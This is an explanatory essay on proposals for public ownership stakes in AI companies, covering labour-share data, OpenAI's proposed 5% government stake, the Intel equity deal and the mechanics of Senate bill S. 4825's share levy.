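# Public ownership stakes in AI companies as a way to share the gains from automation

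## Why the public might want to own part of AI companies

A public stake is a block of company shares that belongs to a government, a public fund, or people by virtue of their citizenship. Governments have held stakes in oil companies, banks and railways for generations. In 2026, American politicians and executives began to discuss public stakes in artificial intelligence (AI) companies. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, a Congressional Research Service (2026) briefing for members of Congress, describes policy papers from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, reported talks at the White House, and a Senate bill, S. 4825, that would move half the shares of certain AI companies into a government fund.

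The public might want a stake mostly for the income. If machines do more of the work, more of what the economy earns goes to whoever owns the machines, and most people own hardly any.

### How automation shifts income from work to ownership

Economists divide the income from production in two. The labour share is the part that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning companies, buildings, machines, software and patents. (The rest also contains depreciation and some taxes, so it is not all profit.)

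The American labour share is at a record low on both of the usual measures. For businesses outside farming, *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) put it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau's index of the same share fell again in the third quarter, which implies a level of about 52.4%. This measure peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, in the series that Phillips charts in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which also includes government, farms and housing. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and the Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, notes that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

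Automation can lower workers' share of income. For example, a company that pays 100 call-centre workers $5 million a year might move most of the calls to an AI service that costs $1 million and lay off 60 workers, which cuts its wage bill to $2 million. Of the $3 million it no longer pays in wages, $1 million goes to the AI supplier. The company keeps the other $2 million as profit, unless rivals that have done the same force it to cut prices.

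Other effects pull the opposite way. Cheaper service can attract more customers, and people spend what they save on something else, so the 60 may find other work, perhaps at better pay. The labour share can fall even while pay rises. Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives the arithmetic:

change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

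So the share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than inflation-adjusted pay per hour. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found, hourly pay rose 3.7%, but consumer prices rose slightly more, so real pay slipped 0.1%. Output per hour rose 2.2%. (The exact calculation uses the prices of what businesses sell, not of what households buy, but the direction is the same.)

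It is hard to attribute much of this decline to AI so far. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published in Liberty Street Economics by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, shows that the share stayed near 63% for a long period that ended in the early 2000s, well before modern AI. It also finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier recoveries, with the share declining within industries and almost nothing coming from a shift towards industries that use few workers. Automation would cause a decline within industries, but so would weaker bargaining power or higher mark-ups. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the recent productivity gains predate AI. Part of the decline also comes from a change in how income is reported. Bernstein cites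 the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to tax changes that led owners of professional firms, such as medical practices, to report their own pay as profit.

Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union told S&P Global (2026) that heavy investment in AI and data storage is already tilting returns towards shareholders, and McGeever (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low*, expects most of AI's savings to go to shareholders too. They may well be right about the direction, but the case for public stakes in AI companies rests on a forecast. Such a stake is therefore closer to insurance than to compensation for a loss that has already happened.

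### Who owns the shares now

A falling labour share would matter less if people owned capital in rough proportion to their wages. But the poorer half of American households held only 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Most of the rest belongs to households near the top. In the third quarter of 2025 the richest 1% held $28.3 trillion, up $5 trillion in two quarters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to its companion series. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 0.1%, about 130,000 households, held $13.3 trillion in early 2026, or around $100 million each on average.

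The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* include privately held corporations as well as listed ones in these figures. This coverage is relevant because AI companies often stay private for years. The figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which the Federal Reserve counts separately, so middle-class households are more exposed to the stock market than the figures show. Still, very little of the gain from rising share prices reaches the bottom half. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

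### What a public fund would change: an example

Suppose an economy has 100 households that earn equal wages, and a total income of $10 million. At first $6 million goes to wages and $4 million to capital, but automation then reverses the two amounts. We can compare a household that owns no capital with one that also has an equal share in a public fund, which holds a quarter of all capital and pays out everything it earns.

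| Household's income | Wages 60, capital 40 | Wages 40, capital 60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $60,000 | $40,000 | −33% |
| Wages plus an equal share of the fund | $60,000 + $10,000 = $70,000 | $40,000 + $15,000 = $55,000 | −21% |

The household without capital loses $20,000, while the household with a share of the fund loses $15,000, because its payment from the fund rises by $5,000 as its wage falls. A fund that owns a quarter of all capital makes up a quarter of the lost wages, so a fund would have to own all capital to make up all of them. A fund that held only part of a few AI companies would own far less than a quarter of the nation's capital, so it would make up far less of the lost wages unless those companies earned a disproportionate share of the new profits.

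The $10,000 that the fund pays at the start comes from income that private owners would otherwise have received. They get 30 of the 40 units of capital income, instead of all 40. Whether they gave away, sold or were forced to hand over their claim to the other 10 matters a great deal to them and to how they respond.

The example also holds total income at 100, which favours the pessimistic case. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, questions the assumption that a smaller labour share means a transfer from workers to owners. If automation made the economy 50% larger, wages of 40% would come to 60 units, and the household without capital would be back at $60,000. With the fund, growth of 27% would restore the household's original $70,000. The fund helps in either case, but it remedies hardship only if growth is too slow or too narrow to keep wages up.

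### What the public would hold

A share is a claim on part of a company's profits after it has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The company can pay those profits to shareholders in cash, as dividends, or reinvest them. A fast-growing AI company has strong reasons to reinvest, so for years a stake in it may be worth only what another investor would pay for it, and that price depends on guesses about distant profits. The Congressional Research Service points out that American share valuations were historically high in August 2026 and that earlier technology booms often ended in sharp falls.

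Most shares also carry voting rights, which let shareholders elect directors and help decide major company questions. A company can issue shares without votes, so a public fund could ask for income alone or for both income and voting rights.

Governments usually hold such shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests in shares and other assets for public purposes. Norway built the best-known one from its oil revenue. The government can spend the fund's return on public services or, as Alaska does, pay it out as a social dividend, a regular cash payment to every citizen.

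Public ownership does not have to mean nationalisation, in which the state takes over a company and becomes responsible for running it. A government with a 5% non-voting stake has no more say over the company's products than someone who owns an index fund. The distinction becomes less clear as the stake grows. Under S. 4825, the stake would be 50% of the equity, with votes and board seats, which is hard to describe as a passive investment.

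A public stake also differs from a tax-funded basic income, even if both pay people the same amount. A basic income of this kind requires the legislature to keep collecting the tax every year, and the public owns nothing if the tax stops. A social dividend comes from an asset the public already owns, so it can grow with profits without a new vote, but it also shrinks when profits fall.

### Freeman's argument, and Meade's

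The labour economist Richard Freeman argued in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2014) that whether automation leaves workers better or worse off depends on who collects the machines' earnings. Once a machine can do a job, its cost limits the wage for that job, since few employers will pay a person much more than the machine costs. That limit falls as machines get cheaper, and being highly skilled does not protect workers if the machine has the same skills. Without ownership stakes, Freeman warned in IZA's summary of the article (2015), "workers will become serfs working on behalf of the robots' overlords".

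Freeman did not claim that wages must fall. If companies can easily add machines while the number of workers stays about the same, workers may become scarce relative to machines and their pay may rise. The argument applies where machines are close substitutes for workers, and people disagree about how many jobs AI will affect in this way.

Freeman's first remedy was for workers to own part of the capital that replaces them, through employee shares and profit-sharing. This does little for the call-centre workers above if the profit goes to the AI supplier rather than their employer, and nothing for people without jobs. Freeman (2018) therefore went further in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, calling for citizens to hold a stake in business broadly, through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds.

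The British economist James Meade had reached a similar conclusion half a century earlier. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he imagined an economy in which highly automated industries needed few workers and a small class of owners took most of the income. He thought that pushing wages up by law or union power would reduce employment, and that very heavy taxes on the rich would weaken the incentive to work and invest. He wanted instead to change who owned property, both by spreading private wealth more widely and by having the state own assets and distribute the return.

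Meade later called one version "topsy-turvy nationalisation". When Britain nationalised industries after the Second World War, the state took over their management but compensated the old owners with government debt, so much of the income still went to them as interest. *Agathotopia* (1989) proposed the reverse. The state would own about half of the nation's company shares, leave management in private hands, and use the income to help pay a social dividend. Freeman started from the worker who loses a job to a machine, while Meade's dividend would go to every citizen, employed or not. Most of the 2026 proposals are closer to Meade's.

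### Whether AI companies will keep the gains

Both arguments assume that the gains from automation become profits for companies whose shares the public could own. A fund that held only AI developers would need those profits to go to the developers in particular. In the call-centre example, the supplier collected $1 million of the $3 million in lost wages, and it would have to spend much of that on chips and electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service, major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that money is revenue for their suppliers. If several developers offer services of similar quality, competition will also push their prices down towards cost, and the gain will pass to the businesses and people who use AI.

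The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations since the Second World War, with most of the rest going to consumers. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Freeman gives the example of Google, which reduced the need for reference librarians. Google's shareholders did very well, but so did everyone who can now look things up for free.

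The usual reply is that a public fund can hold the whole market, so it does not have to guess whether developers, chipmakers or the companies that use AI will profit most. It would also own companies that AI hurts, including the software firms whose revenue automated coding has already cut. Such a fund would still be heavily invested in AI, because eight companies with large AI businesses, including the chipmakers Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Gains that reach users as lower prices would not enter the fund. The public would receive those directly, but in proportion to what each person spends rather than equally.

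The reply seems right on this point. Doubt about who will capture the gains is a good reason to own shares in more than just AI developers, but it doesn't justify owning no capital at all. Yet a broad fund needs far more money than a narrow one, and a government that gets shares only from AI companies would have to sell many of them before it could spread the risk. It would still miss the gains that go to foreign suppliers unless it invested abroad.

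Much therefore depends on whether companies donate the shares, governments buy or bargain for them, or a law compels their transfer. The return has to be large enough to matter to a household, and someone has to decide whether and how to vote the shares. The fund also has to survive changes of government, when ministers want to spend it and former owners want their shares back.

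## Donated, negotiated and purchased stakes

A government can acquire shares without compulsion by accepting them as a gift, negotiating for them or buying them. When a company gives the public newly issued shares, it dilutes its existing owners' stakes. If the gift leaves the public with 5% of the company, an investor who held 10% then holds 9.5%. In a negotiated deal, the public gives something in return, such as a grant or a loan. A government that buys shares at the market price takes nothing from existing owners. It exchanges money for a claim on future profits, and gains only if the shares do better than other uses of the money would have.

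### OpenAI's offer

The best-known plan for a gift comes from OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas first published in April. It proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give a stake in AI-driven growth to "every citizen — including those not invested in financial markets". The fund could hold shares in both AI developers and the companies that adopt their products. OpenAI suggested that policymakers and AI companies work out together who should pay for it, and called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

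Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already gone further in private. He pitched government stakes to President Trump in early 2025 and raised them again with senior officials in spring 2026, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the first report of the talks. Under the proposal, companies would hand over shares voluntarily, and the government might pay the return to households as a dividend. People involved had mentioned stakes of 1% to 5%.

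On June 5 Trump endorsed the idea to reporters. "It almost becomes a partnership with the American public," he said (Axios, *Trump*, 2026), adding that it would make people rich. A month later he hinted at a public "contribution" from AI companies but gave few details (Chow, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, 2026).

The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving 5% of its shares, and that Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March. The talks were still "conceptual", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*.

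If OpenAI gave a stake alone, its shareholders would bear all the dilution while its rivals shared the public goodwill. Having every company give the same percentage solves this problem, but the rivals have to agree. In June, a person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026), so 5% of the company would have been worth about twice as much as the stake OpenAI discussed.

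Anthropic's position is more conditional. In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), it listed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI among the measures governments might consider if economic disruption became severe. A later paper argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people assets in advance instead of compensating them afterwards, with priority for those whose jobs are exposed to AI. The company has also said it is exploring a "digital dividend". The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes this as a payment funded by taxes on the AI sector, so Anthropic would not have to give up any shares.

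### Obstacles to a gift

A company's directors answer to its shareholders. American law lets companies give to good causes, but courts expect a gift to be reasonable in size, and $42.6 billion is far outside the usual range. OpenAI and Anthropic could defend such a gift more easily because they are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Without that status, the directors' safest defence would be that the gift is good for business because it improves the company's standing with voters and regulators, which would confirm critics' suspicion that the gift is meant to buy goodwill.

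The government probably also needs a new law. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. No similar programme covers AI developers. Congress also controls federal spending, so a president would need its approval to pay households a dividend or to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

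David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as Trump's AI czar, objects to government ownership in principle. In a post quoted in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026), he blames Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for inviting such proposals by predicting huge job losses. He warns that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that officials could use the systems to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that he also worries about what Democrats might do with the shares once in power.

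Sacks was responding to S. 4825, and his argument is much stronger against that bill's large voting stake than against a 5% non-voting stake. Officials can already pressure a developer without owning a stake in it. In July 2026 the White House, which owned no part of OpenAI, was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models.

### After the November elections

The reports from the summer describe talks but no agreement. By November, the government holdings described in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* (Harder, 2026) still included no AI developer. Using a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Harder counts more than $30 billion of government investments across nearly 50 deals in semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. Talks about AI stakes may have continued in private, but a completed deal worth tens of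 billions of dollars would have been hard to miss.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January 2027. Any law that a donated stake requires will therefore need their support, although Trump could veto it. Their committees can also investigate the stakes that the government already holds.

Democrats have not settled on a view of government stakes. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that some progressives are planning how they could use the stakes for their own goals after 2028. Jennifer Granholm, who was President Biden's energy secretary, told Harder that the government might take "a little bit of an ownership slice" for national security or competitiveness. Senator Chris Van Hollen is open to stakes but criticises the administration's lack of transparency. Representative Sean Casten called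 buying stakes in public companies "so, so, so dangerous". These Democrats were mostly talking about energy and manufacturing. The elections made government shareholding in general more likely to outlast Trump, but that does not mean there is a majority for an AI fund.

### Whether a gift buys political protection

Critics on the left and right suspect that OpenAI wants protection in return for its shares. The timing gives them some support, because the 5% figure became public days after Washington delayed the release of GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model. Al Arabiya's *OpenAI discusses giving US government 5 pct stake* (2026) describes the company as trying to improve relations with the administration. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move". Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that the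 two companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, dismissed a small stake as "tip money" and wants the government to take as much as 50%.

Altman says he made the proposal because he considers a financial stake the best way to share the benefits of AI with the public. He first raised the idea more than a year before the delay to GPT-5.6, so the delay cannot have been his original motive. If every leading developer contributed equally, OpenAI would also gain no advantage over its American rivals, though the contributions could still protect the industry as a whole.

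If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the government about $4.3 billion on paper. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $5 trillion it collects each year, and few officials would drop a rule to avoid such a loss. The incentive to drop rules grows with the companies' value, however. If the government held 5% of five developers worth $3 trillion each, a 10% fall in their value would cost it $75 billion.

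Public stakes might affect regulation more through voters than through the Treasury. Once households received a yearly payment from AI companies, any rule that hurt those companies would threaten money people had come to count on. Trump said that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're gonna like it better". Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government might become "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" that reduced the value of its investment. A stake in a company might also make it harder for the government to refuse a bailout.

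The risk of favouritism would depend on the terms of the gift. If the government could sell the shares at once and invest in a broad range of companies, it would have little reason to favour one developer. OpenAI's proposal allows for this by describing a fund with diversified assets. If the government had to keep the shares, or if the company could give them in instalments and stop at will, the gift would give the company more leverage over the government. Public accounts of the talks do not specify these terms. Critics can point to a plausible motive and suggestive timing, but the accounts do not identify any favour that the administration granted in return.

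### Shares in exchange for support: Intel and later deals

The United States has already used the second route, in which a company issues shares in return for public money. Intel was due to receive large grants for building factories in the United States. In August 2025, two weeks after Trump had publicly called on Intel's chief executive to resign, the administration converted the unpaid grants into an investment. Intel announced these terms:

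- The government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company. The price was $20.47 a share, about 17% below the market price that day.
- Of that money, $5.7 billion came from unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military.
- The government would get no board seat and would vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions.
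- It would also get five-year warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. They cover another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but the government can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its contract chipmaking business.

The warrants serve a main purpose of the original grants by discouraging Intel from selling its factories. The voting terms give the government less influence than an ordinary shareholder with the same stake would have.

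By early July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios, which put the government's stake at more than $40 billion. Other chip companies' shares had also risen strongly, so it is hard to say how much the government's involvement contributed. It is also hard to say what the public paid, because Congress had already provided the money and under the old terms Intel would have kept it without issuing any shares. The Treasury got a stake for money it had expected to give away, and Intel's owners lost part of a subsidy they had been counting on.

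The administration has made similar deals with other companies. It awarded nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion in grants in return for shares (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Before the Intel deal, the Defense Department had agreed to buy about 15% of MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. Jonathan Hillman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations tracker, told Harder that the deals since January 2025 had also attracted $28.5 billion of private capital. Intel's gain is a poor guide to how the other stakes will perform, because many of the mines and factories will take years to produce anything.

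A government would find it harder to get a deal like Intel's from an AI developer. Intel had lost $18.8 billion in 2024 and had fallen behind its main competitor in manufacturing, so it badly needed the money. AI developers need even more, but private investors have been eager to provide it. In June 2026 Alphabet, which owns Google, increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion. A government that gets shares only from companies that need help will tend to miss the strongest companies.

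The government could offer things that investors can't, such as loan guarantees. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for chip plants with the government but had not sought them for data centres. A developer might also give up some shares in exchange for federal land, electricity connections or faster approval of new models. A company waiting to release a model would value faster approval most, but exchanging it for shares would also be the hardest of these deals to distinguish from selling a regulatory decision.

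The government also has to be able to sell its stakes. After the 2008 financial crisis the Treasury held about 27% of Citigroup, a far larger percentage than it holds of Intel, and it sold those shares gradually during 2010 at a profit. Casten therefore seems too pessimistic in telling Harder that he had "no idea" how a future president could dispose of the Intel stake without wrecking the share price. But ministers may be reluctant to sell whether the price is rising or falling. Hillman suggests a federal chief investment officer to oversee the investments and their sale.

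### Buying shares

A government with money can buy stakes without waiting for a company to donate them or need a rescue. Britain launched a £500 million sovereign AI fund in 2026 to support domestic start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. That sum, about $675 million, would have bought less than 0.1% of OpenAI at its March valuation. The fund may help build a British AI industry, but it is too small to replace much of the pay lost to automation. The Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund, whose purpose is closer to a social dividend.

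The Chinese government has invested venture capital in AI companies for more than a decade. In one study cited by the Congressional Research Service, 71% of the Chinese AI companies that received both government and private venture money got the government money first. This suggests that private investors may treat state money as a signal of quality or political approval. The investments often give the government a say in certain company decisions, so they serve industrial policy at least as much as income.

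American state governments already own AI shares on a large scale through their employees' pension funds. California's main fund, CalPERS, manages more than $500 billion. Companies with large AI businesses make up a large share of the S&P 500, so a pension fund that tracks the index invests heavily in AI. This required no AI legislation. However, the income helps pay the pensions of teachers, police officers and other public employees. Other residents benefit only indirectly, when good returns reduce the amount that taxpayers must add to the fund.

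### The risk of borrowing to buy

Norway bought its shares with surplus oil revenue. The American and British governments run deficits, so unless they raised taxes or cut spending, they would have to borrow to buy shares. Suppose a government borrows $100 billion at 4% interest and invests it for a year. If the shares return 7%, it has $107 billion and owes $104 billion, a gain of $3 billion. If the shares fall 40%, it has $60 billion and still owes $104 billion. Norway would also lose $40 billion on a $100 billion holding in such a crash, but it would have no loan to repay and could wait for prices to recover.

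A government in deficit may not be able to wait for share prices to recover. Prices usually fall in recessions, when tax revenue also falls and spending on the unemployed rises. The government would therefore face pressure to sell the fund's shares at low prices just as it had to borrow more. AI shares carry a particular risk because AI investment has become such a large part of the economy. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers argue disappointing returns on that investment could make a recession more likely. The same event would then hurt both the fund and the tax base.

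There is a reasonable argument for borrowing anyway. Shares have returned more than government bonds over most long periods, and governments can borrow more cheaply than households can. AI shares might also do well in the situation that worries people, when profits are high and wages are low. But most of the extra return is a reward for taking risk, and taxpayers would bear that risk whether they wanted to or not. They would be worst off if AI shares fell and the resulting recession also put them out of work. A government might sensibly accept that risk on a small fund, but a fund large enough to replace much of people's wages would require far more borrowing.

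The same reasoning applies to a gift. A government in debt could sell $42.6 billion of donated shares and borrow that much less. If it keeps the shares, it is in effect borrowing to hold them. It starts out richer because the shares were free, but it is as exposed to a crash as a government that bought them.

### Countries without large AI companies

South Korea has no AI developer as large as OpenAI, but its companies Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make memory chips that are essential to AI data centres. As their market values climbed towards a trillion dollars, Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, suggested a "citizen dividend" from AI's excess profits, according to 鲍's article *美国版“AI全民红利”？* on a Chinese financial news site. The government could fund such a dividend by taxing the chipmakers, without owning stakes in them. Still, Kim's idea shows that a country without a leading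 AI developer can seek a share of the gains from its companies that supply the industry.

Most countries have no such suppliers either, but they can buy shares abroad. Norway's fund owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares on average, including shares in the large American technology companies. Some states have also invested in unlisted developers. Singapore's state investor GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. For a small country, buying shares across the whole world market is safer than investing in a few developers, though any foreign holding carries exchange-rate risk.

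Suppose a country with a national income of $1 trillion loses 1% of it, or $10 billion a year, as work moves to foreign AI services. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, the country would need a fund of $250 billion, a quarter of its annual income, to replace the loss. Few countries without oil have saved that much, and borrowing it would bring the risks described above.

A country that hosts data centres could also ask for shares or warrants in return for land, electricity or tax relief, much as the United States did with Intel. Its bargaining power depends on how easily the company can build somewhere else, and neighbouring countries may offer the same support without asking for shares. The United States has more leverage over the leading developers because most of them are American companies, so Congress can consider requiring them to issue shares.

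## Compulsory transfers of newly issued shares

A share levy requires companies to transfer their own shares to the public instead of paying cash. Because the levy is compulsory, no company can hold back while its rivals contribute, as it could with voluntary gifts. The most developed proposal is S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would make large AI companies issue enough new shares to give a federal fund half of their equity. Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, based on the companies' valuations at the time (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

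The bill draws on the work of law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in shares, in *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025). They did not envision a controlling stake, but they have since defended the bill's higher rate. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that a law would set the same public terms for every company, whereas negotiated deals let companies bribe the president with shares to hold off regulation.

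Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will expire when that Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Which companies would owe shares

The levy would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company could owe half its shares without ever having made a profit. Four kinds of business count:

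- **AI data centres.** These are sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and also sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very high power per server rack.
- **AI computing infrastructure.** This covers chips, computers, networking equipment and storage destined for AI data centres or for training and running models at scale.
- **AI services.** This means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations.
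- **Advanced robotics.** This means researching or making machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work with some independence from human control.

The number 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. It would take 10,000 chips about 12 days to perform that many operations if each performed a million billion a second. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Under S. 4825 the Treasury would adjust the threshold every year, because better training methods would otherwise let companies build equally capable models with fewer operations and escape the levy.

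This threshold applies only to AI services. A company that sells $200 million of network switches to data centres would owe half its shares even if it had never trained a model and made most of its money elsewhere, though the bill would first make it split off the AI part. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had suggested a narrower test for suppliers, based on the proportion of their revenue from AI companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) concludes that the government would get half of "everything from Amazon to Nvidia to Microsoft to SpaceX". That is too strong for companies with large non-AI businesses but about right for Nvidia.

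The definition also doesn't exempt foreign companies. Read literally, it includes Samsung and SK Hynix, but Congress would struggle to make a Korean company issue shares. The bill's rules on companies moving abroad suggest that its drafters had American companies in mind.

Companies that only use AI would owe nothing. In the earlier call-centre example, the levy would give the public half of the AI supplier, which collected $1 million of the lost wages, but no stake in the employer, which kept $2 million.

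### Separating AI from other business

Many of the companies that meet this definition also sell advertising, groceries or office software. The bill would give them 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, under Federal Trade Commission supervision. The public would get shares only in the AI company, which could not own shares in other businesses, lend to them, share directors with them or form joint ventures with them. No business outside AI could own it either, so Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI or move it into a new AI company.

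Ninety days is very short. AT&T, the telephone company, took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982, and its local and long-distance services were easier to tell apart than AI and non-AI business are today. For example, Google's search engine writes answers with the same family of models that Google sells to other companies. Axios compares separating AI from non-AI business to dividing companies into online and offline businesses in 1998.

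Owners would also have a strong reason to put as little as possible into the AI company. They would keep all of the non-AI company but only half of the AI company, so every $1 billion of patents, cash or contracts left in the non-AI company would save them $500 million. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had warned that a levy on a separate AI entity gives companies more room to "play games with the value" of its shares. S. 4825 has no rule for deciding which assets go into which company.

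The bill is also unclear about companies that miss the deadline. One clause postpones the levy until the separation is complete. Another imposes it at the deadline on the separated company, which might not exist yet.

### How new shares dilute the old ones

Companies would have to pay with newly issued shares, even if their own rules limited the number of shares or required a shareholder vote. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent a smaller part of the company.

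Suppose a company has N shares and the public is to own a fraction f of it. If the company issues X new shares to the public, then

f = X / (N + X)

Multiplying both sides by N + X gives fN + fX = X, so fN = X(1 − f), and therefore

X = N × f / (1 − f)

For a 50% stake, f / (1 − f) is 1, so the company must issue 100 new shares for every 100 existing ones. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the same example. For a 5% stake, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, so the company must issue about 5.3 new shares per 100 existing ones. If it issued only 5, the public would own 5 of 105 shares, or about 4.8%.

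The company receives no money for the new shares, so at first its total value V stays the same. The price of a share falls from V / N to V / (N + X), which equals (1 − f) times the old price. Every existing owner's percentage stake falls by the same proportion.

| Public's stake | New shares per 100 existing | Price of a share that was worth $100 | Stake of an investor who held 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
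| 5% | 5.3 | $95 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 25 | $80 | 8% |
| 50% | 100 | $50 | 5% |
| 60% | 150 | $40 | 4% |

The government's purchase of Intel shares also diluted existing owners, but Intel received $8.9 billion in return, whereas a company subject to a levy would receive no payment to offset the loss. The actual fall in price could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts, depending on how investors expect the government to use its votes. Prices would start to fall as soon as the bill looked likely to pass, so people who sold after the law took effect would not escape the loss.

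Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the cost would fall mainly on those most able to pay, since shareholders are mostly wealthy. Axios objects that it would also fall on workplace pension plans. A rough calculation shows that both are right. The eight technology companies mentioned earlier make up about 40% of the S&P 500. If half of their value lay in AI businesses, a 50% levy on that half would cut the index by 10%. Someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in an index fund would lose about $10,000 but get a yearly payment that Sanders estimates at a little over $1,000. A person without shares would get the payment and lose nothing, while someone with $10 million in the same fund would lose $1 million.

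### Shares in every class

The company would have to issue new shares of each class in proportion to the existing ones. Many technology companies have two classes of shares so that founders can keep control after selling most of the company. Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each, and a founder holds 10 special shares with ten votes each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has a majority of the votes, 100 out of 190.

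If the company gave the public 100 ordinary shares, the public would own half the company but have only 100 of the 290 votes, the same number as the founder. Under S. 4825, the public would get 90 ordinary shares and 10 special ones, which would give it half of the votes and reduce the founder's percentage of the votes to 26%. This rule does more than any other in the bill to turn a claim on income into power over the company. A federal commission would exercise that power.

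Bearer-Friend and Polcz had considered this method and two others. A company could put its AI business into a separate entity and give the public shares in that entity, an approach that S. 4825 combines with the first method. Or the company could issue a special kind of share with terms defined by law, which would have let Congress decide separately how much income and how much control to take.

### The levy on later issues

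A company would have to give the fund one new share for each one it sold to investors or gave to an employee, even though Sanders calls the levy a "one-time 50% tax". Otherwise new issues would gradually dilute the public's half.

This makes raising money expensive. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first levy, and the public and private investors each own half. The company sells $20 billion of new shares and gives the public fund the same number for free. It is now worth $220 billion, so the public's half has grown from $100 billion to $110 billion. The new investors hold the $20 billion of shares they paid for, which leaves $90 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $100 billion before. Their $10 billion loss is in effect a 50% tax on the $20 billion the company raised.

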